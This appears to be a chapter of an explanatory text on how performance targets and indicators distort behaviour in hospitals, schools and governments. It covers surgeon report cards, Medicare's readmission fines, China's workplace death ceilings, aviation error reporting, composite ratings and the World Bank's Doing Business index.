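A government could avoid the ratchet by setting the same target for everyone, whatever their past results. Bevan and Hood point out that this worsens crowding at the cut-off, while basing targets on past results to reduce crowding worsens the ratchet.

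Suppose one factory can make 90 units and another 130. If both have a target of 100, the weaker one cannot meet it and the stronger one can stop at 100. If the planner bases each target on the factory's own record, both targets are within reach, but both managers have a reason to hide what their factories can do. American schools have had both problems, the first in Chicago under fixed standards and the second in North Carolina under targets based on earlier scores.

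The conflict is a matter of degree, because a planner can choose to build only part of a good result into the next target. In Weitzman's model with r at 10 per cent, reducing λ from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the remaining share of the reward from a sixth to a half. But targets then adjust slowly, so an organisation that started with an easy target keeps it for years.

England's falling limits on waits for hospital treatment applied to every hospital alike, so a hospital that did well did not raise its own next target. This largely removed the ratchet effect for any single hospital, though hospitals' combined performance might still have influenced the limits ministers set later. Hospitals also still had an incentive to bunch waits just within each new limit.

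### When a change measure is only watched

Managers have little reason to distort a change measure that nobody acts on, but the measure is just as noisy. A head teacher may drop a good method after an unlucky year or keep a useless one after a lucky year, so she needs several years of figures before drawing a conclusion.

A measure without consequences can also be used to check one that has them. In the United States, the National Assessment of Educational Progress tests a sample of pupils in each state, and schools receive no rewards for the results. Kane and Staiger report that between 1992 and 1996, Kentucky's gains in fourth-grade mathematics were four times as large on the state's own accountability test as on the national one. The state test put more weight on general problem-solving, which may explain part of the gap. But when researchers asked Kentucky teachers what explained the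 state test gains, more than half said familiarity with the test had been important, and only 16 per cent credited broad improvements in knowledge and skills.

In North Carolina, scores rose by similar amounts on both tests, which makes its improvement more believable. But the share of pupils left out of the state's national test sample also grew by 10 percentage points between 1992 and 2000, more than in any other state, while most states were granting more pupils special arrangements such as extra time. Kane and Staiger calculate that even if all the excluded pupils would have had the lowest scores, leaving them out could explain at most 0.25 standard deviations of improvement. This is less than the 0.42 standard deviations by which the state's gains in eighth-grade mathematics exceeded those in the rest of the country.

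## Penalties for errors

Staff who face a penalty for every recorded death, infection or escape can prevent the error, avoid the cases where it is likely, relabel it as something else, or fail to record it. The public wants only the first, but all four make the figures look better.

Suppose a surgeon operates on 50 patients a year, of whom 45 have a 0.5 per cent risk of dying and five have a 20 per cent risk. The expected number of deaths is 45 × 0.005 + 5 × 0.2 = 1.225, a death rate of 2.45 per cent. If he refuses the five, his expected rate drops to 0.5 per cent, although he is no better at surgery. The table compares this with the other responses, assuming that half of the five would die without the operation.

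| Response | What happens | Recorded death rate | Expected deaths among all 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The surgeon operates on everyone | 2.45% | 1.2 |
| Prevention | A safer technique halves every patient's risk | 1.2% | 0.6 |
| Avoidance | The surgeon refuses the five sickest | 0.5% | 2.7 |
| Relabelling | He blames half of the deaths on other illnesses | 1.2% | 1.2 |
| Failure to record | Half of the deaths never enter the register | 1.2% | 1.2 |

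Avoiding operations produces the best record but the most deaths. An investigator can detect it by following everyone who needed the operation, including those who never had it. Relabelled deaths should appear as an unexplained rise in another category. Unrecorded errors don't appear in the hospital's statistics, so finding them requires a separate source, such as death certificates or a patient survey.

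### Surgeons who choose their patients

Risk adjustment is the usual defence against surgeons avoiding sicker patients. It compares how many of a surgeon's patients die with how many would be expected to, given how sick they were. If the adjustment is accurate, a surgeon gains nothing on average by refusing sicker patients. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) explain in *Is More Information Better?* why he may still refuse them.

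A surgeon usually knows more about his patients than any database does. Suppose five of his 50 patients each have a 20 per cent risk of dying, but statisticians using their records estimate it at 10 per cent. If the other 45 have an average risk of 0.5 per cent, the statisticians expect 0.725 deaths among the 50, when the true expected number is 1.225. The surgeon then appears to lose 69 per cent more patients than he should. If he doesn't operate on those five, his results match the prediction.

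Weak surgeons have a further motive to avoid very sick patients. The gap between good and bad surgeons is probably widest among these patients, so a weak surgeon who operates only on healthier ones is hard to tell apart from the best.

Even if the risk adjustment is perfect, a good surgeon may fear a run of bad luck. In the example, the chance of three or more deaths in a year is about 11 per cent if he accepts everyone and 0.15 per cent if he refuses the five high-risk patients. Refusing them is safer for him if three deaths would ruin his reputation and an unusually good year would do little to improve it.

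New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990 and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Earlier studies of New York found dramatic improvements in care, but Dranove and colleagues object that those studies included only patients who had the operation. The death rate in that group can fall simply because surgeons turn away the sickest patients.

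Dranove and colleagues therefore studied elderly patients admitted with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, many of whom are candidates for a bypass. A heart attack is an emergency, so surgeons have little influence over who enters this group. The records came from Medicare, the federal insurance programme that covers most Americans over 65. They compared the change in New York and Pennsylvania with that in all other states.

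After publication, bypass patients in the two states became 4 to 5 per cent healthier relative to those elsewhere, measured by the hospital care they had needed in the previous year, but heart attack patients as a whole did not. The share of heart attack patients who had a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points from a base of 13 per cent, and the increase was entirely among people who had not been in hospital the year before.

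Among sicker patients, the rate of readmission with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points from a base of 9.4 per cent, and the rate of further heart attacks rose by 0.5 points from 5.5 per cent. The evidence on deaths is weaker, because the increase among sicker patients was statistically significant under only one of two assumptions about when New York's reports took effect. Spending also rose. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the reports did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

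The evidence that surgeons selected patients is fairly strong. In a 1996 survey by Schneider and Epstein, 63 per cent of cardiac surgeons said the reports had led them to accept only healthier candidates, and 59 per cent of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

The harm to sicker patients is harder to explain. In the main comparison, they were about as likely to have a bypass as before. Fewer had angioplasty, in which doctors widen the blocked artery with a balloon, but the rate fell by at most 1.7 percentage points. Even if every missing angioplasty had led to a readmission, that would not account for the whole rise in heart failure. Delays in treatment, which the study also found, may explain the rest, but so might some unrelated change in the two states' hospitals. When Dranove and colleagues used only three nearby states for comparison,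 they still found harm to sicker patients, and those patients' bypass rate fell too, by about one percentage point.

Another difficulty is that published reports also influence patients. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality report cards* (2012) points out that patients choose surgeons at the same time as surgeons choose patients. If the sickest people leave a weak hospital for a better one, the weak hospital's remaining patients will be healthier on average, even if no surgeon has refused anyone. Dranove and colleagues did find better matching of this kind, as sicker heart attack patients moved towards teaching hospitals. But moves between hospitals in the same state can't explain why the additional bypasses across the state went only to healthier people.

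Healthcare Economist concludes from this study and a later one by Chen and Meinecke that report cards lead to both patient selection and better care only when they are public. If so, a government that keeps the results private to prevent selection would also prevent the improvement in care.

Performance monitoring could instead cover what happens to patients whom surgeons refuse. For organ transplants, Bird and colleagues suggest monitoring deaths on the waiting list and the number and risk of transplant recipients, as well as how long the transplants last. A surgeon who refused the sickest patients would improve one figure but worsen another.

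### Fines for readmissions

The largest American experiment with error penalties is the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, which fines hospitals over patients who return soon after they leave. Congress created the program in 2010, and the fines began in 2012. Robert Yeh, a cardiologist quoted in AJMC's *HRRP may have done more harm for patients with heart failure and pneumonia*, put the total fines since then at nearly $2 billion.

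The program first covered heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia. A readmission counts if a patient whom the hospital discharged alive enters any hospital within 30 days, for almost any reason. Gupta (2021), in *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, studied the program's effects, and Gupta's online appendix gives the formula for the fine:

penalty rate = sum over conditions of [max(0, r − 1) × b] / B.

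Here r is the hospital's risk-adjusted readmission rate for a condition divided by the average for all hospitals, b is what Medicare paid the hospital to treat that condition over three years, and B is what Medicare paid it for all inpatient care in those years. Both payments exclude extras such as money for training doctors. Medicare then cuts all its basic inpatient payments to the hospital in a later year by the penalty rate, which the law caps at 3 per cent.

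Suppose Medicare paid a hospital $300 million over the three years.

| Condition | Readmissions relative to average (r) | Payments for the condition (b) | Excess × payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 1.10 | $9 million | $0.9 million |
| Heart attack | 1.05 | $6 million | $0.3 million |
| Pneumonia | 0.90 | $6 million | 0 |

The penalty rate is 1.2 / 300, or 0.4 per cent. If Medicare pays the hospital $100 million in the penalty year, the fine is $400,000. The good result for pneumonia does not reduce the fine, so Gupta expects hospitals to concentrate on improving their weak departments and not their better ones. Because r is relative to the average, some hospitals will always have excess readmissions, however much all of them improve.

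A hospital can reduce readmissions by treating patients better the first time or by arranging care for them at home. It can also lower the count by treating returning patients in the emergency department and sending them away, or by keeping them under observation without formally admitting them. A patient who dies at home within 30 days without returning does not count as a readmission either.

#### What reduced readmissions

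Readmissions for the three conditions fell after the program began. Gupta compared hospitals that faced larger and smaller penalties and attributes two-thirds of the fall to hospitals' response to the penalties. He attributes about half of the reduction to better care and the rest to selective admission of returning patients. Selective admission isn't always harmful, since some returning patients may not need a bed, but a lower readmission rate doesn't show which patients needed one.

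*Association Between Financial Incentives in Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program and Hospital Readmission Performance*, by Hoffman and Yakusheva (2020), also found that hospitals facing larger penalties improved more between 2016 and 2019. They attribute about a third of this relationship to regression to the mean, since a large penalty is often partly due to bad luck.

A different comparison found no effect. *Association between Medicare's Hospital Readmission Reduction Program and readmission rates across hospitals by medicare bed share* compared hospitals by their share of Medicare patients, on the reasoning that those with a larger share had more to lose, but readmissions fell by similar amounts whatever the share. This may be a poor test of the penalty. Gupta's formula implies that the fine depends on excess readmissions and on the money earned from the penalised conditions,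 and a hospital can have many Medicare patients but no excess readmissions.

Changes in coding are a third possible explanation for the fall. Suppose 20 per cent of a hospital's patients return, exactly as the risk adjustment predicts. If its clerks start to record more of each patient's existing illnesses, the prediction might rise to 22 per cent. The hospital then appears to have 9 per cent fewer readmissions than expected, although just as many patients return. This need not involve dishonesty, because the new records may be more accurate than the old ones.

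How much coding contributed is unclear. *Association of the New Peer Group–Stratified Method With the Reclassification of Penalty Status* (2019) leaves open whether better care, different decisions about whom to admit, or exaggeration of patients' illnesses reduced readmissions at hospitals that serve many poor patients. Hoffman and Yakusheva say that a 2011 change in the reporting of diagnoses does not explain their results, but their data begin five years after the change and so cannot show how much it contributed to the earlier fall. A change that affected all hospitals alike could account for part of the third of the fall that Gupta does not attribute to the penalty.

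#### The dispute over deaths

A hospital that hesitates to readmit patients may turn away some who need treatment. In 2018 Rishi Wadhera and colleagues examined more than 8 million hospital stays between 2005 and 2015 to see whether more patients had died as a result. According to NEJM Journal Watch, after the government announced its penalties for readmissions, the death rate within 30 days of discharge rose by 0.22 percentage points among patients with heart failure or pneumonia, but did not rise among heart attack patients.

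MDedge's *Summaries of Must-Read Clinical Literature, Guidelines, and FDA Actions* reports that, in the same study, deaths within 45 days of *admission* did not rise significantly for any of the three conditions. This makes the first result harder to interpret. Counting from admission includes people who die in hospital. If more dying patients went home or to a hospice for their last days, deaths after discharge would rise without any more people dying.

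*Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After Hospitalization* (Khera and colleagues, 2018) found the same rise in deaths after discharge for heart failure and pneumonia, but starting before the program. The trend did not change when the government announced the program or when the fines began. Deaths in hospital fell for all three conditions, which is consistent with some patients dying at home who would previously have died in hospital.

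Both teams therefore agree that more of these patients were dying after discharge, but they disagree about whether the program accelerated the rise. Because the program covered almost the whole country and left few comparable hospitals outside it, the answer depends on how one projects the earlier trend. Gupta avoids this problem by comparing hospitals with different penalties, and finds that the penalty reduced deaths from heart attack. This does not rule out harm to patients with the other two conditions.

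*Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older* provides some evidence against such harm. Readmissions for heart failure fell twice as much among black patients as among white patients, yet deaths rose only among the white patients at the same hospitals. If fewer readmissions had caused the deaths, one would expect deaths to rise more among black patients. However, *Hospital value-based payment programs and disparity in the United States*, a 2022 review, cites research by de Lancer Julnes and Choi that found higher mortality among heart failure patients after the fines began. The evidence is too weak to show whether the program caused these deaths.

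### Complications that hospitals have to look for

Medicare learns of readmissions from the bills they produce, but many complications are detected only if the hospital tests for them. A separate scheme, the Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program, cuts Medicare payments by 1 per cent for the quarter of hospitals with the worst scores for infections and other harm to patients during their stay.

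Suppose two hospitals each operate on 1,000 patients, and 20 patients at each develop a blood clot. One scans anybody who might have a clot and finds 18. The other scans only patients with obvious symptoms and finds eight. The recorded rates are 1.8 and 0.8 per cent, so the first hospital seems more than twice as dangerous and may lose money, although it has treated ten more people for a potentially fatal condition. It could improve its score by ordering fewer scans. Auditors would find nothing wrong with the records, as with the 48-hour target for doctors' appointments.

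According to the 2022 review, Hsu and colleagues studied four types of infection at 618 hospitals and found no improvement associated with this program or with another Medicare payment scheme that ran alongside it. That result is hard to interpret because better prevention lowers the recorded rate and more testing raises it. Hospitals may have done both, or neither. To tell which, a researcher would need to know how often each hospital tested and what share of the tests were positive.

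### China's ceilings on accidental deaths

In 2004 China gave each province a "death ceiling", an annual limit on deaths at work, which seem much harder to hide than blood clots. The responsible official could be denied promotion if the province exceeded its ceiling, so the ceiling worked much like a veto target. Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang studied the results in a 2017 paper, which Fisman discusses in the AEA's *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017).

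Reported deaths fell by about 45 per cent between 2005 and 2012, roughly what the ceilings required. But when Fisman and Wang divided each province's reported deaths by its ceiling, the results bunched at or just below one, with a sharp drop above it. This drop appeared only in the full-year totals, not in the figures for the first three quarters.

Real safety improvements, such as closing dangerous mines in December, are unlikely to fully explain this pattern, because the number of deaths also varies by chance. If fatal accidents are independent, the total for a province with about 325 deaths in a typical quarter would vary by about 18 either way, and by more if some accidents kill several people. Safety measures could bring the total well below the ceiling, but they could hardly bring it so close to the ceiling so often.

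Fisman argues that officials adjusted the figures in some way other than leaving deaths unreported, since there is a body count. He compares this with press reports that Chicago police, under pressure to reduce murders, had reclassified some as natural deaths. In both cases the death itself is difficult to conceal, but an official still decides how to classify it.

Liu (2023), in *Where Are the Missing Dead?*, looked at which kinds of death disappeared from the figures. She used reports of 13,350 fatal accidents between July 2000 and the end of 2005 to compare provinces subject to the new incentive with others, before and after it began. Reported deaths fell by 33.8 per cent and reported accidents by 29.4 per cent. The whole decline came from sectors where officials could not monitor one another, and none of it from road traffic. If the ceilings had simply made work safer, one might expect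 fewer deaths on the roads too.

The contrast is uncertain. The estimates in Liu's online appendix imply a fall of 42 per cent outside road traffic, but the margin of error for road traffic is wide enough to include a fall of the same size. Safety may also be easier to improve in a mine than on a road.

*Death versus GDP!* (2012) takes the decline in deaths as evidence that the ceilings worked, but also links the ceilings to more dishonest reporting by local officials. In *Uncovering coal mining accident coverups*, Yang, Krul and Sims (2022) challenge the official account of steadily safer mines by examining accidents kept out of the statistics.

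### Why punishment can dry up reports

Most mistakes do less damage than a mining accident, and often only the person who made the mistake knows about it. A nurse who nearly gives a patient the wrong drug can say nothing, or she can report it, which might lead the hospital to store two similar bottles further apart.

Suppose the penalty for the mistake is F, the chance that someone discovers it anyway is p, and the additional penalty for hiding it is C. If the nurse cares only about penalties, she will report the mistake when

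F < p × (F + C), or equivalently C > F × (1 − p) / p.

If the chance of discovery is 90 per cent, the additional penalty for concealment, C, only has to be one-ninth of the penalty for the error, F, but at 10 per cent it has to be nine times F. Raising F makes things worse, because C has to rise in proportion. Near misses are the least likely to be discovered, since nobody was hurt. Reports of them are also among the most useful, because the hospital can learn from them before a patient dies. A hospital that punishes near misses will receive fewer reports of them, and its managers may take the decline as a sign that care has become safer.

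The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying in the United States, waives some penalties for people who report their own errors. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System on the FAA's behalf. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics report mistakes and hazards to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and files a report within ten days, the FAA will generally not fine the pilot or suspend their licence, even if it learns of the violation from another source. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

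The system brings the penalty for a mistake close to zero if the pilot reports it, but keeps the full penalty if he stays silent. Reporting is therefore safer even when the mistake is unlikely to be discovered. It also matters that the reports go to NASA, because a pilot may doubt a promise of leniency from the agency that can take away his licence.

However, the reports cannot serve as an indicator of safety, because they are voluntary. An airline with many reports may have careless pilots or unusually candid ones, and if the regulator ranked airlines by the number of reports, pilots would again have a reason to keep quiet. Hospitals may also find the system hard to copy, because surgeons do not share their patients' risk the way pilots usually share the consequences of a crash with their passengers.

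### When a penalty is the right tool

Penalties are easier to defend when an error is rare, clearly defined and hard to hide, as a prison escape is. The prison counts its inmates every day, the police have to look for anyone missing, and there is little room to argue about whether an escape took place. This makes an escape difficult to relabel or conceal. It is also difficult for a governor to avoid taking prisoners who are likely to escape if the prison service decides where prisoners go.

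Rare failures are easier to penalise fairly because an inspector can examine each case. A prison with one escape in five years can find out how the prisoner got out, and the sanction can then depend on what staff did. But no one can tell from 15 deaths among 500 heart patients which deaths better surgery would have prevented. Even for rare failures, an automatic penalty would punish bad luck. If every prison were equally well run and averaged one escape every five years, about 18 per cent would have at least one escape in any given year.

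Wrong-site surgery, such as an operation on the wrong knee, meets the same conditions reasonably well. The patient will notice, the surgeon can't blame an existing illness, and refusing sick patients does little to prevent it. A post-operative infection meets them less well because it is common, depends partly on how ill the patient was, and may go unrecorded if nobody takes a sample. China's ceilings applied to an event that was hard to hide, but people could argue about how to classify it, and the officials who risked penalties controlled the figures. An independent body could have taken over deciding which deaths counted, though officials could still have tried to keep accidents from being reported to it.

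## Combining many indicators into one verdict

A hospital can do well on waiting times but badly on infections or cleanliness. A regulator that wants to give it a single verdict, such as a grade or a place in a league table, needs a rule for combining these results, and that rule creates incentives of its own.

### Averages and all-or-nothing rules

Under a *compensatory rule*, a high score on one indicator offsets a low score on another. The usual form is a weighted average,

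S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where each x is a score and the weights w add up to 1. Under a *conjunctive rule*, an organisation must reach the required score on every indicator, and one failure is enough to fail it overall.

An invented hospital with £300,000 to spend shows how differently managers might respond.

| Indicator | Score now (out of 100) | Cost of one more point |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting times | 55 | £50,000 |
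| Infection control | 70 | £25,000 |
| Cleanliness | 65 | £10,000 |

If the regulator uses a plain average, the hospital starts at 63.3. Spending all the money on waiting times would raise the average to 65.3, while spending it all on cleanliness would raise it to 73.3. The managers could raise it slightly further by cutting infection control, because each £25,000 moved to cleanliness would lose one point on infection control and gain two and a half on cleanliness. The average therefore gives managers a reason to sacrifice the indicator that costs more to improve for the one that costs less, whatever patients need most.

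If the regulator instead requires at least 60 on every indicator, only the waiting-times score needs to improve. Raising it to 60 costs £250,000, and the managers gain nothing by spending on the other two indicators. They could even let infection control slip from 70 to 60. But if the waiting-times score had started at 40, raising it to 60 would cost £1 million. The hospital could not afford that even if it let the other two scores slip to 60 and spent the savings on waiting times. It would fail whatever it did, so the rule would give it no reason to improve anything.

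Averaging indicators makes sense when strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. Clean wards do not make up for operations on the wrong patient, so a regulator has good reason to make some standards compulsory. But a conjunctive rule, under which a hospital must meet every standard to pass, makes the verdict depend on the hospital's worst result, and that result may be due to bad luck.

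### England's star ratings

The star ratings that England published from 2001 to 2005 used both kinds of rule. The key targets worked roughly like a conjunctive rule, because a trust that failed badly on them got no stars however well it did elsewhere. The other indicators formed what Bevan and Hood call a "balanced scorecard", in which good and bad results could offset one another. This scorecard helped to distinguish between trusts that had done well enough on the key targets.

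Although the ratings used about 50 measures, they were therefore narrower than they appeared. A trust in danger of failing a key target, such as a maximum waiting time, had almost nothing to gain from doing well on the scorecard until that danger had passed. This concentration on key targets probably helps to explain why waiting times fell so much, but it also meant that the many other measures did little to protect work outside those targets.

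Each rating also covered a whole trust. Bevan and Hood point out that a three-star trust could contain a scandalously poor clinical service, and a zero-star trust could contain an excellent one.

Adult critical care was one of the few fields with good enough data to compare hospitals' star ratings with patients' outcomes. Rowan, Harrison and colleagues (2004) made this comparison in *Hospitals' star ratings and clinical outcomes*, using the 2001–02 ratings of 102 of England's 166 acute hospital trusts. They estimated each patient's risk of dying before leaving hospital and compared the predicted deaths with the actual deaths.

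Crude death rates were about 4 per cent lower in trusts with three stars than in those with none. But 52 per cent of university hospitals had three stars, compared with 29 per cent of the others, and the higher-rated trusts tended to admit less severely ill patients to critical care. Once Rowan and colleagues allowed for this, the relationship between stars and mortality was no longer statistically significant (P = 0.4), so anyone who checked the ratings against the crude rates would have been falsely reassured.

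A non-significant result does not rule out a small difference, and critical care may not be typical of the rest of a hospital. Rowan and colleagues had not expected a relationship, because the star ratings depended mainly on a few process measures, such as waiting times, and hardly at all on patient outcomes. Their finding is therefore better evidence against using the ratings to judge clinical quality than against the waiting-time targets themselves.

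### How far ranks depend on the weights

Somebody has to choose the weights, because no calculation can settle how many points of patient safety are worth one point of waiting time. A small change in the weights can reverse the order of two hospitals. If hospital A scores 80 for waiting times and 60 for safety, and hospital B scores 62 and 76, A leads by 70 to 69 with equal weights. If safety counts for 55 per cent instead of 50, B leads by 69.7 to 69.

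In a long league table, many hospitals have nearly the same average, so a small change in the indicators' weights can move a hospital past several others. If two unrelated indicators both follow bell curves, changing their weights from 50:50 to 60:40 would typically move a hospital in the middle of a table of 117 up or down by about nine places.

Jacobs, Goddard and Smith (2005), in *How robust are hospital ranks based on composite performance measures?*, tested this with data on 117 English acute hospitals. They separated the variation that hospitals could control from the variation they could not, built a composite score, and ran simulations to see how stable it was. Random variation alone made the scores considerably uncertain. Changes to the weights and to the rules for combining the indicators also mattered, and subtle ones could move some hospitals by almost half the table. The typical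 move was presumably smaller, since these were the hospitals most affected. But the chief executive of one of them could have been praised or dismissed because of a technical choice that nobody outside the department had noticed.

England's 2025 league tables have a similar structure to the star ratings. According to the UK government, each trust's average score across a set of metrics determines which of four segments it falls into. Under NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework*, the tables rank trusts by segment first and by average score second. A conjunctive rule can override the average, since a trust that is in deficit, or that receives money to cover one, cannot rise above segment 3, the second lowest. NHS Providers, which represents the trusts, calls this override "too blunt an instrument". A trust with an excellent average and a small deficit ranks below every trust in segment 2,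 so its managers have a strong reason to put its finances first.

Segment boundaries also turn small differences into large ones. In the second quarter of 2025/26, NHS England reported that 38 trusts had changed segment since the previous quarter. Six moved because of the financial override and eight because their average score had changed significantly. The other 24 moved although the change in their score was too small to meet NHS England's threshold for significance. Another nine trusts had significant changes in their scores but stayed in the same segment. NHS England said it would review the 24 individually before changing how it supported or intervened in them. This limits the practical harm, but their published segments had already changed.

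### The arithmetic of many tests

Chance affects conjunctive rules in a particularly simple way. If an organisation passes each of n independent tests with probability p, the chance that it fails at least one is

1 − pⁿ.

If an acceptable hospital has a 98 per cent chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, it has a 33 per cent chance of failing at least one, since 0.98²⁰ is about 0.67. A regulator that required a perfect record would therefore fail about a third of its acceptable hospitals every year, and mostly different ones each time.

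The opposite error arises when an organisation can repeat a test and submit only its best result. A water company with a contaminated reservoir might have a 5 per cent chance of drawing a clean sample. If it takes ten samples and submits the cleanest, its chance of passing rises to 40 per cent.

| Number of tests or tries | Acceptable organisation fails at least one test | Unacceptable organisation passes at least one try |
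|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% |
| 5 | 10% | 23% |
| 10 | 18% | 40% |
| 20 | 33% | 64% |
| 50 | 64% | 92% |

The sample the company files really was clean, so the company need not falsify anything. The regulator is misled because it doesn't know about the other nine. If the company had to report all ten and at least half had to be clean, it would pass less than once in 10,000 attempts.

The regulator could reduce false failures by making each test easier. To limit them to 5 per cent with 20 tests, an acceptable hospital would have to pass each test 99.7 per cent of the time. But easier tests also let more bad hospitals through. If scores follow a bell curve, a hospital whose true level is one standard deviation below the original pass mark would have a 40 per cent chance of passing that test, up from 16 per cent.

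These figures assume that the tests are independent. If a bad week affects every result, failures overlap and fewer acceptable hospitals fail overall. At the extreme, if all 20 tests always gave the same result, the chance of failing would be 2 per cent, the same as with a single test, but the other 19 tests would give the regulator no new information.

### Schools that had to pass for every group of pupils

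Several American states, for example, required a school to reach its target both for all its pupils together and for each sizeable racial or economic group, so that a good average could not hide the neglect of a minority. Kane and Staiger (2002) examined the effects of these rules in *Racial Subgroup Rules in School Accountability Systems*.

California gave every school an index of its test scores. Each pupil counted for 200, 500, 700, 875 or 1,000 points, depending on which fifth of the national distribution they were in, from lowest to highest. Lifting a pupil out of the lowest fifth was therefore worth 300 points, while moving one into the top fifth was worth 125. Each year the school had to close 5 per cent of the gap between its index and 800, so a school at 620 had to gain 9 points.

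High scores could offset low ones in the index, but a school won the award only if every sizeable group of pupils also met its own growth target. A group counted if it had more than 30 pupils and made up at least 15 per cent of the school, or if it had more than 100 pupils. Kane and Staiger compare this rule to making a school flip a coin once for each group and giving it the award only if every flip comes up heads.

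In schools with white, African American and Latino groups, 83 per cent met the target for white pupils, 87 per cent for African American pupils and 90 per cent for Latino pupils. Only 69 per cent met all three. If the results had been independent, the figure would have been 0.83 × 0.87 × 0.90, or 65 per cent, so the comparison with coins is fair. In 11 per cent of these schools, only the white pupils missed the target, which does not fit well with the idea that the rule mainly caught schools neglecting minorities.

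The rule hurt small schools most because their groups were small and so had noisy scores. Among the smallest fifth of elementary schools, 82 per cent of those with one group won an award, compared with 47 per cent of those with four or more, even though the more diverse schools had improved slightly more overall (36.0 points against 33.4). Minority pupils are more likely to attend diverse schools, and Kane and Staiger estimate that the rule therefore cost the schools of African American and Latino pupils more than $6 million a year in awards.

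Texas judged schools against a fixed level of proficiency instead of growth, so lasting differences between groups mattered more than luck. To be rated "exemplary", a school needed 90 per cent of its pupils, and 90 per cent of each counted group, to be proficient. A group usually counted once it made up 10 per cent of the school. Among schools where 9 per cent of pupils were Latino, 42 per cent were rated exemplary, compared with fewer than 20 per cent of schools where the share was 10 per cent.

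That gap gave schools near the line a reason to reclassify pupils by race or to keep some of them away on test day. Kane and Staiger found some bunching of Texas schools with just under 10 per cent African American pupils, but none for Latino pupils and none in California, so the evidence of this kind of gaming is weak.

A conjunctive rule can also lead schools to focus on whichever result is holding down their rating. Deming and colleagues (2016), in *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, note that Texas high schools were rated on their worst combination of subject and group, such as mathematics for white pupils. This gave some schools a strong incentive to concentrate on particular pupils, subjects and year groups. In one sense the rule was meant to do this, so it should be judged by whether the pupils it was supposed to protect learned more.

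Kane and Staiger found that minority pupils scored no higher in schools where their group was just large enough to count than in schools where it was just too small. The comparison is imperfect in Texas, because schools near the line might not have known until after the test whether a group would count, and so might have prepared as if it would. The same result in California is more persuasive, because schools there knew in the autumn before the test. *The Effects of Subgroup-Specific Accountability on Teacher Job Assignments, Turnover, and Attrition* reports that later evidence on whether subgroup rules narrowed the gaps between groups is mixed.

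The federal No Child Left Behind law extended the principle to the whole country. Kane and Staiger expected that, without the subgroup rule, about 20 per cent of schools in each state would fail at first because of where the law set the minimum. With the rule, they expected two to four times as many to fail in southern and western states with large minority populations. When most schools fail, parents and officials cannot easily pick out the worst.

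One suggested change is to pay awards in proportion, so that a school whose successful groups contain 75 per cent of its pupils would receive 75 per cent of the money. This makes the rule partly compensatory, which softens the effect of bad luck, but it would also let a school neglect a small group and lose little money.

### Whether more indicators reduce gaming

In the multitask model, measuring neglected work helps if the new measure is good enough to base rewards on. For example, if a regulator had tracked late follow-up appointments at the Bristol Eye Hospital, the hospital would have found it harder to meet its target for new patients by delaying existing ones.

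Adding indicators also reduces the reward attached to each one. Patient Safety Learning, a charity, reports that NHS England's new framework increased the number of metrics for acute trusts from 23 to 35. The number under effectiveness and efficiency rose from four to ten. If every metric counted equally, the weight of each would fall by about a third. Managers would then gain less by manipulating any one metric, but also less by improving the performance it measures. They would also have more indicators to choose from when looking for an easy way to raise the average.

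Each indicator needs records that somebody has to check. Bird and colleagues warn that the burden of collecting data grows with the number of indicators. They recommend choosing a limited number of broad dimensions of performance, partly because each dimension usually needs several indicators to cover it properly. If the audit budget stays the same, auditors will check each of 35 sets of records less closely than they would each of 23, which could make misreporting easier.

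The effect on noise depends on the combination rule. More tests make a conjunctive rule fail more acceptable organisations. An average can become more reliable, which matters because, as Austin, Ceyisakar and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking hospital performance based on individual indicators*, point out, many indicators cannot rank hospitals accurately by themselves. But averaging only helps if hospitals that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. With n equally weighted indicators, the share of the variance in the average that reflects lasting quality is

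V(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / (V(1 + (n − 1)ρ) + N).

V is the variance in each indicator due to lasting quality and N the variance due to luck, as in the formula for death rates. The new term, ρ, is the correlation between lasting quality on one indicator and on another. The formula assumes that luck on different indicators is independent. When V equals N, lasting quality accounts for half the variance in a single indicator. Combining ten indicators with a ρ of 0.3 raises that share to 79 per cent. If ρ is zero, the share stays at 50 per cent however many indicators the regulator adds, because real differences between hospitals average out as fast as luck does.

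A long list of indicators also gives almost everybody a result to boast about. An ordinary hospital has an 88 per cent chance of finishing in the best tenth on at least one of 20 unrelated indicators. Its managers can highlight that result in the annual report, and a minister defending a policy can pick out a favourable national figure in the same way.

Adding indicators therefore seems most useful against output distortion, if good measures of the neglected work exist. It does much less against misreporting. The star ratings also suggest that the number of indicators matters less than which of them can decide the verdict, since adding a fifty-first measure to the scorecard would hardly have changed how a trust responded to a key target.

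### Pressure on the body that compiles the verdict

People whose work is measured have a reason to distort the figures. When a single ranking attracts enough attention, they can also put pressure on the people who calculate it.

The World Bank's *Doing Business* index ranked 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to run a company. It took a simple average of scores on topics such as starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes. Governments made the ranking a target. In 2012, for instance, Vladimir Putin ordered his government to raise Russia from 120th place to 20th by 2018.

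The Bank suspended the index in 2020 after finding irregularities in the data for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan, and ended it in September 2021. WilmerHale, a law firm the Bank had hired to investigate, reported that a draft of the 2018 edition had put China in 85th place. At the time the Bank was asking its members to agree to a capital increase, and China was an important member. The investigators concluded that staff, under pressure from senior management, looked for ways to improve China's position and changed some of its data. The published edition put China 78th, the same as the year before. Kristalina Georgieva, who had been the Bank's chief executive, rejected the findings about her role. By then she led the International Monetary Fund, whose board kept her in post.

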